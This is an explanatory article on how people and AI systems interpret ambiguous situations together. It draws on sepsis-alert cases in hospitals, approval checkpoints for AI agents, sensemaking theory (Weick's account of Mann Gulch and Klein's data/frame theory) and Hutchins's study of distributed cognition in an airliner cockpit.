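# Human-in-the-loop sensemaking: how people and AI systems interpret situations together and where the collaboration breaks down

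## What keeping a human in the loop means

In human-in-the-loop sensemaking, people and AI systems work together to decide what is going on when the evidence is ambiguous. Sensemaking means building and revising an account of a situation that is good enough to act on. A nurse does it at a bedside, and a process operator does it when two gauges disagree. Software now does part of that work. Organisations that worry about its mistakes usually keep a human in the loop, which means a person must decide or approve before the system's output takes effect. Psychologists and engineers have studied how people share work with automatic machines since at least the early 1950s, when the machines were for air traffic control.

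In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, describes an elderly woman who had just arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, and refused, warning that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument prescribed dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding volume. The story rests on Hart's word. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, and the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1374*, uses the qualifiers "purportedly" and "reportedly".

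The flag on the screen was an interpretation that the patient probably had sepsis, and a hospital protocol tied that flag to an action, giving fluids. Hart objected to the action. He could have done so without disputing the interpretation, since the woman could have had sepsis and still have been the wrong patient for a large volume of fluid. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, rejected the interpretation itself when an alert marked one of her patients as septic. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that she was sure the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukemia. Hospital rules still required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override. A more accurate alert would have helped Beebe, but it might have done nothing for Hart, whose hospital needed a better rule about what to do when the alert is right.

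### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and changes something in the world as a result. A person is in the loop if the output has no effect until she decides or approves. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can step in. She is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can stop it, even if somebody reads the log later.

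Cognizant, an IT services company, uses the first two arrangements for its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software). Babak Hodjat, its chief AI officer, explained the difference in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. If legal, regulatory or ethical criteria apply, a person must sign off on any transaction an agent initiates. Otherwise, the agents act alone, and a person sees a transaction only if the system, often a second agent, flags it as out of scope or out of context. Cognizant is moving work from sign-off to flagging as its trust in the agents grows. With flagging, a transaction that is wrong but looks ordinary may never reach a person.

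These labels describe where a person sits in a sequence, but not how much power she has there. The fluid could not be given without Hart, yet under the protocol he had nothing to decide, and his refusal looked like defiance until a doctor took his side. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser whom TechTarget also interviewed, argues that a human in the loop needs the authority to say that something is wrong without being penalized for it. Laws that call for human oversight run into the same gap. IAPP's *Human in the loop in AI risk management* notes that the EU's AI Act calls for such oversight of high-risk systems.

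The person's job also varies. She may take advice, supervise a running process, work with a conversational system, or approve an agent's proposed actions. These jobs differ a good deal in what she can see and change.

### Taking advice from a classifier

Sepsis alerts usually come from a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Engineers train it on many past cases with known outcomes, and the training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores separate the patients who had sepsis from those who did not. The program then scores each new patient and sends an alert if the score passes a threshold that somebody chose. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes a tool that uses more than 150 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs and current medications, and sends an advisory to the emergency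 nurse.

The person who takes such advice sees the output alongside her own evidence, some of which may not be in any record. She can change her own decision but not the model or the threshold, and, as Beebe found, local rules may limit even that decision. Her evidence may also overlap with the machine's more than she realises. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* describes an early-warning score that appears each hour as green, yellow or red. The software computes it partly from patterns in what nurses write down, so a red score that seems to confirm a nurse's worry may reflect her colleagues' worry, or her own.

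Four numbers describe how well a classifier does. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. The base rate is how common the condition is among the patients under watch. Take an invented ward of 1,000 patients with a base rate of 5%, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

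| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (40 + 855) / 1,000, or 89.5%, which sounds good until one notices that a program that never raised an alert would score 95%. What the nurse needs to know is how likely an alert is to be true:

(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

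Here that comes to 40 / 135, or about 30%. If the same classifier is used on a ward where 20% of patients have sepsis, the figure rises to 67%.

Albert Wu, a health-services researcher at Johns Hopkins, told the American Medical Association that most earlier systems of this type had been wrong much more often than right. Even a fairly decent classifier will produce that result when the condition is rare. (Some classifiers are poor. Later evaluations found a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic substantially less accurate than its marketing claimed, according to Scientific American; Epic points to studies in which outcomes improved, and has released a second version.) A nurse on the invented ward who dismissed every alert would be right seven times in ten and would miss 40 septic patients. We therefore learn very little about whether people overrule the machine well by counting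 how often they do it.

Alerts with many false alarms can still be worth having. UC San Diego's *Study* credits a sepsis algorithm in the university's emergency departments with a 17% reduction in mortality, and CU Anschutz reports a 35.6% decrease in mortality risk in a randomised study of the nurse-based score in nearly 60,000 patients. Both results are for care with the tool as a whole and do not isolate what the nurses' judgement added to the alert.

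### Supervising a process

A supervised process keeps running whether or not its supervisor acts, while an adviser's output waits for someone's decision. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do. The supervisor of a chemical plant or an autopilot sees what the designers chose to measure and show through displays, trends and alarms. She can change settings, switch modes, take manual control or shut the process down.

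Because the process continues by default and nobody asks her to decide, she first has to notice that a decision is needed. If her understanding of the situation no longer matches what the plant is doing, she may have the authority and the controls to fix a problem without knowing that it exists.

### Working with a conversational system

A large language model is a neural network, a very large adjustable formula, that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to respond usefully to questions and instructions. It produces a reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything already in the conversation.

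The user of a chatbot built on such a model has more freedom than someone who receives an alert. She chooses the question, supplies the background, and can rephrase the question or reject the answer. This freedom also lets her influence the answer, since a question that assumes a diagnosis invites an answer that fits it. She has nothing like the table above to guide her, because researchers can count errors over a fixed set of questions, but her next question may resemble none of them.

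Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical records. One physician there credited it, in Scientific American, with finding critical information in a cancer patient's records, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a definitive diagnosis. This is one user's favourable anecdote, but it shows the tool's appeal, because the clinicians could check the information once they had it. Omissions are harder to catch, because an answer that leaves out something important may still look complete, and only someone who reads the record will find the gap. People who use chatbots to reduce their reading are unlikely to read the record every time.

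### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is usually a language model that software connects to tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. The model generates a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. So an agent can go through a long chain of interpretations and small actions before a person sees anything.

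The approver typically sees a proposed action, perhaps with a summary of the steps behind it, and can accept, refuse or amend it, or take over. People can easily mistake her approval of the action for agreement with the interpretation it is based on. Suppose an agent proposes a refund because it concluded several steps earlier that a parcel went missing. To check that conclusion, the approver has to go back to the tracking data.

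Where designers put the checkpoint also matters. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for online tasks, booked restaurants and bought concert tickets. At key moments it switched to a "takeover mode" so that the user could enter login credentials or payment details. Stopping there makes sense for security, but those aren't necessarily the points where the agent is most likely to have misunderstood what the user wanted. At Amazon, according to reports in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. How much this helps depends on whether the senior engineer has time to work out what the change does.

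### Dividing the work

The best-known early attempt to divide work between people and machines is a list in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a study that Fitts (1951) edited and wrote with nine other psychologists. They judged people better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged the machines of the day better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, brief storage followed by complete erasure, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. They added that they could not foresee what machines people might build later, and classifiers are now built to perceive patterns. They also doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these broke down. They argued that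 a monitor with nothing to do loses attention, and cannot decide well in an emergency without having followed the traffic all along. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead.

Later writers replaced the two columns with a scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation for remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then recommends one, then selects one that the human is free to ignore. At level 5 it carries out its selection if the human approves, which is the plainest case of a human in the loop. At level 6 it announces the action in time for the human to stop it, so the human is on the loop. From level 7 the computer acts first, and the remaining levels differ in whether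 the human finds out. At level 10 the computer determines both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

A single scale of automation fits the sepsis cases badly, because the software did much of the interpreting but none of the treating. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. On that model, Hart's hospital had automated the analysis, and its protocol then came close to automating the selection as well, with no extra software.

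The main objection applies to lists and scales alike: dividing the tasks changes the tasks. Fitts's approach later acquired the nickname MABA-MABA, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces to "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that such methods treat automation as a substitution, as if one could lift a function out of a person's job, give it to a machine and leave the rest as it was. In fact people have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, gave Scientific American an example. He estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, and hospital policy obliges bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Evaluating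 those alerts was nobody's task before there were alerts. (Kaiser Permanente replies that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions with the care teams.)

The objection seems right about what happens, but it doesn't offer much of a rule to a designer who must decide today whether to automate something. Dekker and Woods would have her ask how to make people and automation get along together, which is a better question but harder to answer before the system exists. Policymakers face a similar difficulty. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both.

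Keeping a human in the loop may not improve the result. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists cases in which the person has no real power to fix anything, and others in which the system gives her too little information to decide. The Straits Times adds that AI systems generate work for review quickly, and that people tend to trust a machine even after a warning. A company can have all of these problems and still truthfully say that a human approves every decision.

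## Sensemaking: how people decide what is going on

Before Adam Hart could object to the fluids, he had to work out what kind of patient he had. Organisation theorists and cognitive psychologists both call this sensemaking, but they mean slightly different things by it. Organisation theorists mostly study how a group reaches an account that lets its members carry on together, while cognitive psychologists study what one person does when the facts stop fitting their understanding of the situation.

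### Plausible before accurate

The organisation theorists mostly follow the psychologist Karl Weick. His *Sensemaking in organizations* (1995) lists seven properties of sensemaking. It depends on who people take themselves to be. It is retrospective, because people can give meaning only to what has already happened. It is enactive, meaning that people's actions change the situation they are trying to interpret. It is social, it never really stops, and it starts from a few cues that people pick out of everything around them. Finally, people look for an account that is plausible enough to go on with, rather than an accurate one.

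Sensemaking is retrospective, even though people at work spend much of their time looking ahead. Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, explains this with Kierkegaard's remark that people live life forwards but understand it backwards. For example, a nurse starts a drip and finds out what she has done only when she sees the patient's breathing get worse. Weick also repeats a definition that he and two colleagues published in 2005, which describes sensemaking as the "ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing" and doesn't require those images to be accurate.

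It can be reasonable to act on a plausible account of a situation before knowing whether it is accurate. Someone who waits for an accurate account may act too late, and acting on a rough one usually turns up new information. But this works only if the results can reveal a mistake. Weick describes an argument by Wilkinson (2009) about infants born at 22 or 23 weeks. If doctors expect such an infant to die and withdraw life support for that reason, the infant will die and nobody will learn whether the prediction was sound. Even when contrary information does appear, according to Weick, people who have settled on an interpretation tend to read it as confirmation.

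### The fire in Mann Gulch

Weick's best-known example of sensemaking going wrong is a forest fire in Montana on 5 August 1949. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) takes the facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote places, landed shortly after 4 p.m. The spotters on the plane expected the crew to have the fire under control by ten the next morning. The crew's radio broke on landing. A ranger who had been fighting the fire alone joined them, and the foreman, Wag Dodge, sent the crew along the north side of the gulch towards the river while he ate a quick meal.

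Soon after Dodge caught up with them, he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the crew round and led them up a steep slope through tall grass, with 30-foot flames gaining on them. He told them to drop their tools. Then he lit the grass ahead of the crew and told everyone to lie in the burnt patch, where the main fire would have no fuel, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, two men got through a crevice in the ridge, and the other thirteen died.

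Weick argues that the crew's understanding and organisation broke down together. The men expected what they called a 10:00 fire and explained away signs that this one was worse. Dodge, the foreman, had stopped for supper and one of the men was taking photographs, which made the fire seem less serious. The line stretched out, leaving nobody at the back to repeat orders. When Dodge told the men to drop their tools, he took away what made them firefighters, and when he gave the order that would have saved them, it sounded mad. Weick calls this a cosmology episode, in which people lose both their sense of what is happening and the means of rebuilding it.

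*Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post that checks Weick's story against Maclean's book, finds part of it unsupported. According to Maclean, smokejumpers in those days called every fire they jumped on a "ten o'clock fire", so the name did not reflect a judgement about this one. Maclean also reports that after about an hour in the gulch the men had stopped expecting to finish by morning. The terrain hid the fire from them when it turned deadly. The post's criticism seems right, since Weick writes of a "stubborn belief" but his own list of events shows the crew growing uneasy.

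The men could see the escape fire, and Dodge was beside it telling them what to do. They may have been unable to make sense of it, or they may have understood it well enough and thought the ridge offered a better chance, as it did for the two who got through the crevice. Weick quotes the second in command as apparently saying "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here", which fits either reading. The case illustrates well how an order can lose its meaning, but it is weak evidence that this is why the men died.

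*Making sense of the sensemaking perspective* (2014), a review article, found that only a handful of researchers had engaged critically with Weick's approach. His Mann Gulch paper remains a starting point for work on other disasters. For example, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) build on it in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, a study of a 2013 fire in Arizona that killed 19 firefighters.

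Wildland firefighters have a protocol for acting when their account of a fire may be wrong. As Weick describes it, they post lookouts and keep in communication so they can act on what they think they know. They also choose at least two escape routes, and safety zones to retreat to, in case they are wrong.

### Data and frames

Weick describes what sensemaking is like but says less about how a person gets from one interpretation to another. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues tried to explain this. *Data-Frame Theory*, a short statement on Klein's website, says that people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. Matuschak's reading notes, *Klein et al*, quote the group's 2007 definition of a frame as "an explanatory structure that defines entities by describing their relationship to other entities". A frame can be a story, a map, a script or a diagnosis.

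In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) explain that one or two early facts serve as anchors and call up a frame, which then guides what the person looks for, ignores and expects next. On this view nobody starts from raw data, because people with different frames notice different things. At a house fire, a fire commander looks for danger to the crew, while an arson investigator studies the colour of the smoke for signs of an accelerant.

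New information may not fit a person's frame. The theory lists six things a person may do with a frame: elaborate it, question it, preserve it, compare it with others, seek a new one, or re-frame. An invented case illustrates all six.

A 68-year-old woman comes to hospital with a fever, a dry cough and shortness of breath, and an X-ray shows shadows at the base of both lungs. Her doctor thinks of pneumonia. The fever and the shadows are the anchors, and pneumonia is the frame. (If a sepsis alert had come up first, the software would have supplied the frame.) The doctor elaborates this frame by listening to the chest, ordering blood tests and asking whether anyone at home is ill. The doctor then starts antibiotics and expects an improvement by the third day, but passes over one slightly strange blood result, a raised count of eosinophils, which are white cells that often increase in allergic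 reactions.

On the third day the patient is no better. The frame led the doctor to expect improvement, so she questions it. She might still preserve it by telling herself that older patients recover slowly and that a few more days of antibiotics will work. Klein's group call such arguments knowledge shields. They are hard to guard against because they are often true, and a good doctor doesn't drop every diagnosis at the first result that doesn't fit.

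Suppose she compares pneumonia with two alternatives, heart failure and a blood clot in the lungs, and looks for evidence to tell them apart. An ultrasound of the heart is normal and a CT scan shows no clot. She no longer has a diagnosis she believes in, so she has to seek a frame. She looks for new anchors by asking what changed in the weeks before the illness. The patient mentions that she started taking nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, every night to prevent bladder infections. The doctor remembers that this drug occasionally inflames the lungs.

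She reframes the case as a drug reaction. The eosinophil count, which she had discarded, is now among her best evidence, and her goal changes from killing bacteria to stopping the drug. The theory sets no fixed order for these steps, and a real case might skip several or repeat them. The theory also doesn't specify when the doctor should have stopped defending the pneumonia diagnosis.

### What experts do differently

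Sieck and colleagues tested the theory on army specialists in information operations, whose job is to influence what people in an area know and believe. In the first year, six experts and six novices read reports one at a time from peacekeeping scenarios set in Bosnia and said what they thought was going on. Both groups reasoned in much the same way, looking for causes and connections even among messages the researchers had added as noise. The experts found more connections and were more willing to question the quality of the data, while the novices were more likely to dismiss an important message as irrelevant.

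The team later recoded the transcripts of eleven participants to see how they divided their time among the six activities. The coders could distinguish only three:

| Share of sensemaking remarks | Experts | Novices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elaborating | 64% | 61% |
| Questioning | 32% | 37% |
| Comparing | 5% | 2% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. The coders also never recorded anyone pointing out an anomaly, although the theory treats anomalies as a usual trigger for sensemaking. This was a weak test of the theory because the researchers had used these sessions to build it.

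The report puts more emphasis on another result from the same transcripts, that experts tended to settle what was happening before they discussed what to do, whereas novices mixed the two. This would be useful to anyone who trains people, but with only five experts the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Neither was the finding that experts hedged their statements less (p = .085).

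A larger experiment had 60 participants. Twenty were laypeople, 23 were novices close to the end of their training, and 17 had field experience. They read about an Afghan governor who supported the new government but had been seen with its enemies, and explained what they made of him. (In the real incident behind the scenario, he was trying to build bridges between local groups.)

| | Laypeople | Trained novices | Field experience |
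| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questioned the evidence against him | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Wanted to suspend judgement | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Mentioned Afghan culture | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| Considered that he might be pro-US | 50% | 17% | 47% |

In the last row, the trained novices unexpectedly did worse than people with no training. Perhaps their course had taught them to look for enemies before they had the experience to doubt what they found. This explanation is a guess, and the groups were small, but it would fit the idea that a new frame can narrow what people see.

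The same people also read about Serb students in Kosovo who rode to college on a bus with a military escort. When the army withdrew the escort vehicles, the number of riders fell from at least 60 a day to 10. Five of the 17 participants with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43. Equally few asked who was really making the decision, and it was the students' mothers. Only three participants in all suggested the right answer, and experience made no difference. They had a written scenario and nobody to question, so a good question could not help them much.

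Klein's group also found that confidence tended to rise with experience. They had expected experts to be less sure of themselves in confusing situations, since an expert should know how many stories might fit. Experience seems to give people more frames and a better idea of what to ask, but not a different way of thinking. Several participants, including some nominated as experts by their colleagues, thought that information operations was too new a field to have any experts.

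### What it costs to find out

The doctor in the invented case could get a new fact by asking her patient, but an intelligence analyst may have thousands of documents to read before a deadline. Researchers who study such work treat sensemaking as information processing in which every step takes time and effort. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik, Pirolli and Card, 1993) describes it as a search for a good representation, such as a table or an outline, into which people then encode what they find. Some of the data won't fit, and if enough is left over, people change the representation and start filling it in again. They choose representations partly to make the rest of the task take less time and effort.

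In *The sensemaking process and leverage points for analyst technology*, Pirolli and Card (2005) divide the work of intelligence analysts into two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for documents, puts the promising ones in a "shoebox", reads them, and copies the useful pieces into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, she arranges that evidence in a schema such as a timeline, builds a case for one or more hypotheses, and presents her conclusions. She can move backwards at any point. If she doubts a hypothesis, for example, she may return to the evidence file or search for more documents.

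Each step is costly in its own way:

| Step | Result | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and filter | Shoebox | A broad search takes time to sift, and a narrow one misses things |
| Read and extract | Evidence file | Close reading, and the follow-up searches it prompts |
| Schematise | Timeline, chart or table | Keeping many pieces of evidence in mind at once |
| Build a case | Hypotheses with support | Thinking of alternatives and looking for evidence against the favourite |

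The work of replacing a frame may give people a reason to keep it that has little to do with stubbornness. An analyst who gives up her hypothesis on Thursday may have to rebuild a timeline she has been working on since Monday. It can be rational for her to tolerate a few facts that don't fit, at least for a while.

Easier search helps much more with the work at the top of the table than with the work at the bottom. Sieck and colleagues warned in 2007 that tools that condense raw data, such as charts of who communicates with whom, cannot give an analyst understanding, because she still has to interpret the summary through her own frames. A language model can now write the hypothesis too, but the analyst still needs some way to judge it.

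### Awareness and decisions

Pilots and plant operators often use another term, situation awareness. *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995) defines it at three levels. At level 1 a person perceives the relevant elements around her, at level 2 she understands what they mean for her goals, and at level 3 she can project what they will do in the near future. All three levels describe what she knows at a given moment, whereas Klein uses "sensemaking" for the process of gaining that knowledge.

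A commuter on her usual road can have all three levels of awareness without doing any sensemaking. She sees brake lights, understands that traffic is slowing, and expects to stop. A driver who knows she is lost may be doing a lot of sensemaking, comparing street names, the sun and a half-remembered map, without yet knowing where she is. Klein's group collected 14 stories of this kind from their own researchers while building the theory. A driver who is lost but hasn't noticed lacks good awareness and sees no reason to look for it.

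Weick would resist part of this because he thinks sensemaking never stops. But in 2020 he took up a distinction between absorbed and deliberate sensemaking. The commuter copes with her surroundings while absorbed in the drive, and her sensemaking becomes deliberate only when something interrupts her. Klein's theory covers the deliberate kind, which makes the disagreement smaller.

Sensemaking also differs from decision-making, since people often make sense of things with nothing to decide. Attfield, Fields and Baber, in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, imagine a friend who loves museums but turns down a visit to one. His behaviour makes no sense until we learn that he likes only natural history museums and this was a cultural one. That explains his refusal, and nobody has to decide anything. A nurse can also act on a decision without forming her own view of the patient, for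 example by starting fluids because the protocol calls for them.

The two are harder to separate when an interpretation leaves only one thing to do. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, whose study of the incident Weick quotes, denied that the pilots had "decided" to pull the trigger in any useful sense. He thought they were trying to make sense of what they saw, and that in their place he might have made the same mistake.

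This is a fairer way to begin an inquiry than looking for bad decision-makers, and it directs investigators to whatever misled the pilots. But it can also excuse too much, because people making sense of a situation still have to decide when to stop looking and act, even if everything afterwards follows from what they believe.

### How much the word "frame" explains

Attfield and colleagues like the data/frame theory but think it uses the word "frame" for both general beliefs and beliefs about a particular case. A doctor has general beliefs about pneumonia and a specific belief that this woman has it. When the doctor in the invented case changed her mind, she gave up the specific belief and kept everything she knew about pneumonia. A doctor who discovered that a familiar disease could look quite different from the textbook description would have to change the general belief, which is much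 more work.

The confusion also affects the six activities. Elaborating a frame can mean making a general idea more precise, such as going from "dog" to "border collie", or filling in details about the case at hand. Attfield and colleagues propose separating generic frames from instantiated ones, which are generic frames applied to particular data. For instance, a blank pre-flight checklist is a generic frame that a pilot instantiates by filling it in. This distinction seems a clear improvement, and Klein's group could accept it without giving up anything important.

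Attfield and colleagues also argue that one frame is rarely enough, so they speak of a situation picture, built from many frames at different levels of detail and sometimes by several people. In a military exercise they studied, an analyst had to identify enemy units from intercepted radio messages. He compared a message's frequency with a printed table of radios and crossed out those that could not have sent it. He did the same with a table of call signs. Then he combined the remaining options with a chart of the enemy's command structure to work out which unit was speaking. He needed several frames to do this, and some of the knowledge was in paper tables that other people had prepared.

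Klein's group could reply that they never said a person could use only one frame. They held that even experts mostly work with fragments, small pieces of cause and effect that they assemble as needed, as the invented doctor did when she connected a bladder drug with inflamed lungs. But a frame can now be a diagnosis, a fragment of one, a printed table or a whole picture made of these, and such a broad meaning makes the word less informative.

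A more serious problem is that the theory can describe almost any behaviour after the event. If the doctor sticks with pneumonia, she is preserving the frame; if she drops it, she is re-framing; and if she does a bit of both, she is comparing frames. Sieck and colleagues say that the six activities appear necessary and sufficient to cover the sensemaking they observed, but a list this broad would also cover much that they didn't observe.

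Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, say that their account offers "nonobvious, testable hypotheses". The theory holds that people use at most three or four anchors to arrive at a frame, and that experts and novices follow the same general process. An experiment could contradict either claim. The army studies offer some support for the second, though their numbers were small.

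The six activities are more of a vocabulary. They give an investigator good questions to ask about a case, such as what the anchors were and which facts somebody explained away. To test them, a researcher would have to say beforehand which results should make the doctor question the pneumonia diagnosis and which she will explain away. The theory doesn't yet settle that, and Sieck and colleagues wrote that the workings of the six activities needed more precise specification. Attfield and colleagues' proposed changes would help define a frame, but they also add values, goals and physical actions, which gives the theory still more ways to describe whatever happens.

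## Distributed cognition: thinking done by people and their tools together

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people and tools can remember, compute and interpret, and that researchers can study these processes in the system as a whole. For example, when the analyst in Attfield and colleagues' exercise crossed rows out of a printed table, some of his reasoning took place on the paper, and a researcher who studied only his mind would have missed it. The best-known example is an airliner slowing down to land.

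### How a cockpit remembers

Cognitive scientists explain what a person does by asking how she represents information and transforms those representations. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot who had watched crews on more than 100 flights, argues that the same questions can be asked about a cockpit "with little modification". The cockpit is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can look at the dials, cards and levers and listen to what the pilots say, but have to infer what is in a pilot's head.

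The aircraft is an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. A wing shaped for fast flight gives too little lift at low speed, so the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back, in stages, as the plane slows. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, and flying below it risks a stall, in which the wing loses lift and the plane drops. Extending the flaps much too early puts heavy air loads on them, so the timing has to be fairly exact. The right speeds also depend on the plane's weight, which differs from flight to flight.

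About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a panel. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 lb. She opens a booklet that has a card for every 2,000 lb, turns to 122,000 lb, and props it up where both pilots can see it. Nobody has to do any arithmetic, because the card has the right speeds printed on it along with the weight. She reads the speeds aloud and her colleague repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of his or her own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The markers divide the dial into regions:

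| Airspeed in knots | Wing setting needed |
| --- | --- |
| Above 227 | Slats and flaps in |
| 177 to 227 | Slats out |
| 152 to 177 | Slats out, flaps at 11° or 15° |
| 128 to 152 | Slats out, flaps at 28° or 40° |
| Below 128 | Danger |

Ten or fifteen minutes later the plane begins to slow. As the needle nears a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next setting and the other pilot moves the lever. They have to know what each marker stands for, but neither has to remember the number 227 or even read it. They can see whether the needle is close to the marker, so they no longer recall one number and compare it with another.

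A fifth marker, coloured orange, shows the target speed on the final approach. The pilot who is not flying must speak up if the speed strays from it by more than five knots. Instead of subtracting, she can check whether the needle still points at some part of the marker's base, which happens to be about ten knots wide. The engineers drew the marker to be easy to find without covering more than one large tick on the scale, not to help with this check. An engineer who wrote the specification for a similar instrument on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification doesn't give the width of the base.

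Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, partly by means of such markers. He thinks it is a mistake to call the markers memory aids, as people usually do, because the pilots' memories are no better than they were and the pilots now use their memories less.

### How cross-checking exposes mistakes

Once the crew has set the markers, the same speeds are on the card, on two dials and probably in both pilots' memories, so the pilots can catch errors by comparing the copies. On the final approach, one pilot reads "Flight instruments and bugs" from a checklist. Each pilot then checks their own markers against the other's dial and the card before answering "Set and cross-checked".

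Each comparison can catch only some mistakes. If one pilot sets a marker at 125 instead of 152, the two dials differ. If the crew chose the wrong card, the dials match each other and the card, and the pilots will find the mistake only by looking at the weight panel, a few inches above the card's usual place. If the panel itself shows the wrong weight, everything matches, and the mistake will be caught only if a pilot thinks the speeds look odd for a plane this heavy.

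Someone also has to believe that the discrepancy is real. Hazlehurst (2003), in *The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System*, retells a simulator experiment that Lauber described in 1984. A crew needed to dump fuel for about 12 minutes to reach a landing weight of 570,000 lb. The flight engineer calculated four and a half minutes, the captain accepted this without comment, and the engineer stopped after three. Later the captain noticed that the weight indicator read 647,000 lb and decided to land anyway. The engineer spent a minute and a half rechecking his calculations and said the weight computer must be wrong. They landed 77,000 lb too heavy. The indicator had shown the correct weight, but the engineer explained it away, much as the invented doctor in the previous section might have explained away her patient's third day of fever.

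### From one cockpit to a general theory

*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) proposes the theory as a foundation for designing computer systems. The theory's first principle is that the boundaries of a cognitive process take in whatever elements work together to carry it out, which may be several people and their equipment or only part of one person's mind. The second is that the mechanisms of cognition include events outside the brain, so moving a marker or reading a number aloud can be a step in remembering, just as an event in someone's brain can.

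Researchers who follow these principles find that cognitive work may be spread across the members of a group, between a person's mind and her surroundings, and over time. The landing shows all three. Two pilots share the work of watching and speaking. The regions on the dial exist only because the pilots know what the markers mean. The crew also does the fiddly work during a quiet period so that they can use the result when they are busy.

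Hollan and colleagues also offer a practical reason to study whole cockpits. By 2000 most new airliners showed airspeed on a "tape", a scale that moves past a pointer on a screen. The tape displayed the speed correctly, but its designers had inadvertently removed features of the round dial that pilots used. Boeing then put a copy of the old dial on the screens of its 737-700. Hollan and colleagues think the designers could have made a better tape if they had understood how pilots used the dial, which is plausible. It would still take an experiment to find out whether crews fly worse without those features, and the researchers want observation to lead to experiments.

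Erik Hollnagel and David Woods arrived at a similar view from engineering. In work that began in the early 1980s, they proposed that designers treat the operator and the machine as one joint cognitive system. Hutchins follows a piece of information as it moves from a card to a voice to a dial, while Hollnagel and Woods pay more attention to how well the whole system keeps control of a changing situation. They draw the system's boundary to suit the problem. A study of the flap lever can leave out air traffic control, but a study of why the plane had to slow down early has to include it.

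In *Distributed cognition in flight operations*, Harris calls the tools in such systems "cognitive amplifiers". The phrase fits the speed markers badly, because they replace remembering with an easier task without strengthening anyone's memory.

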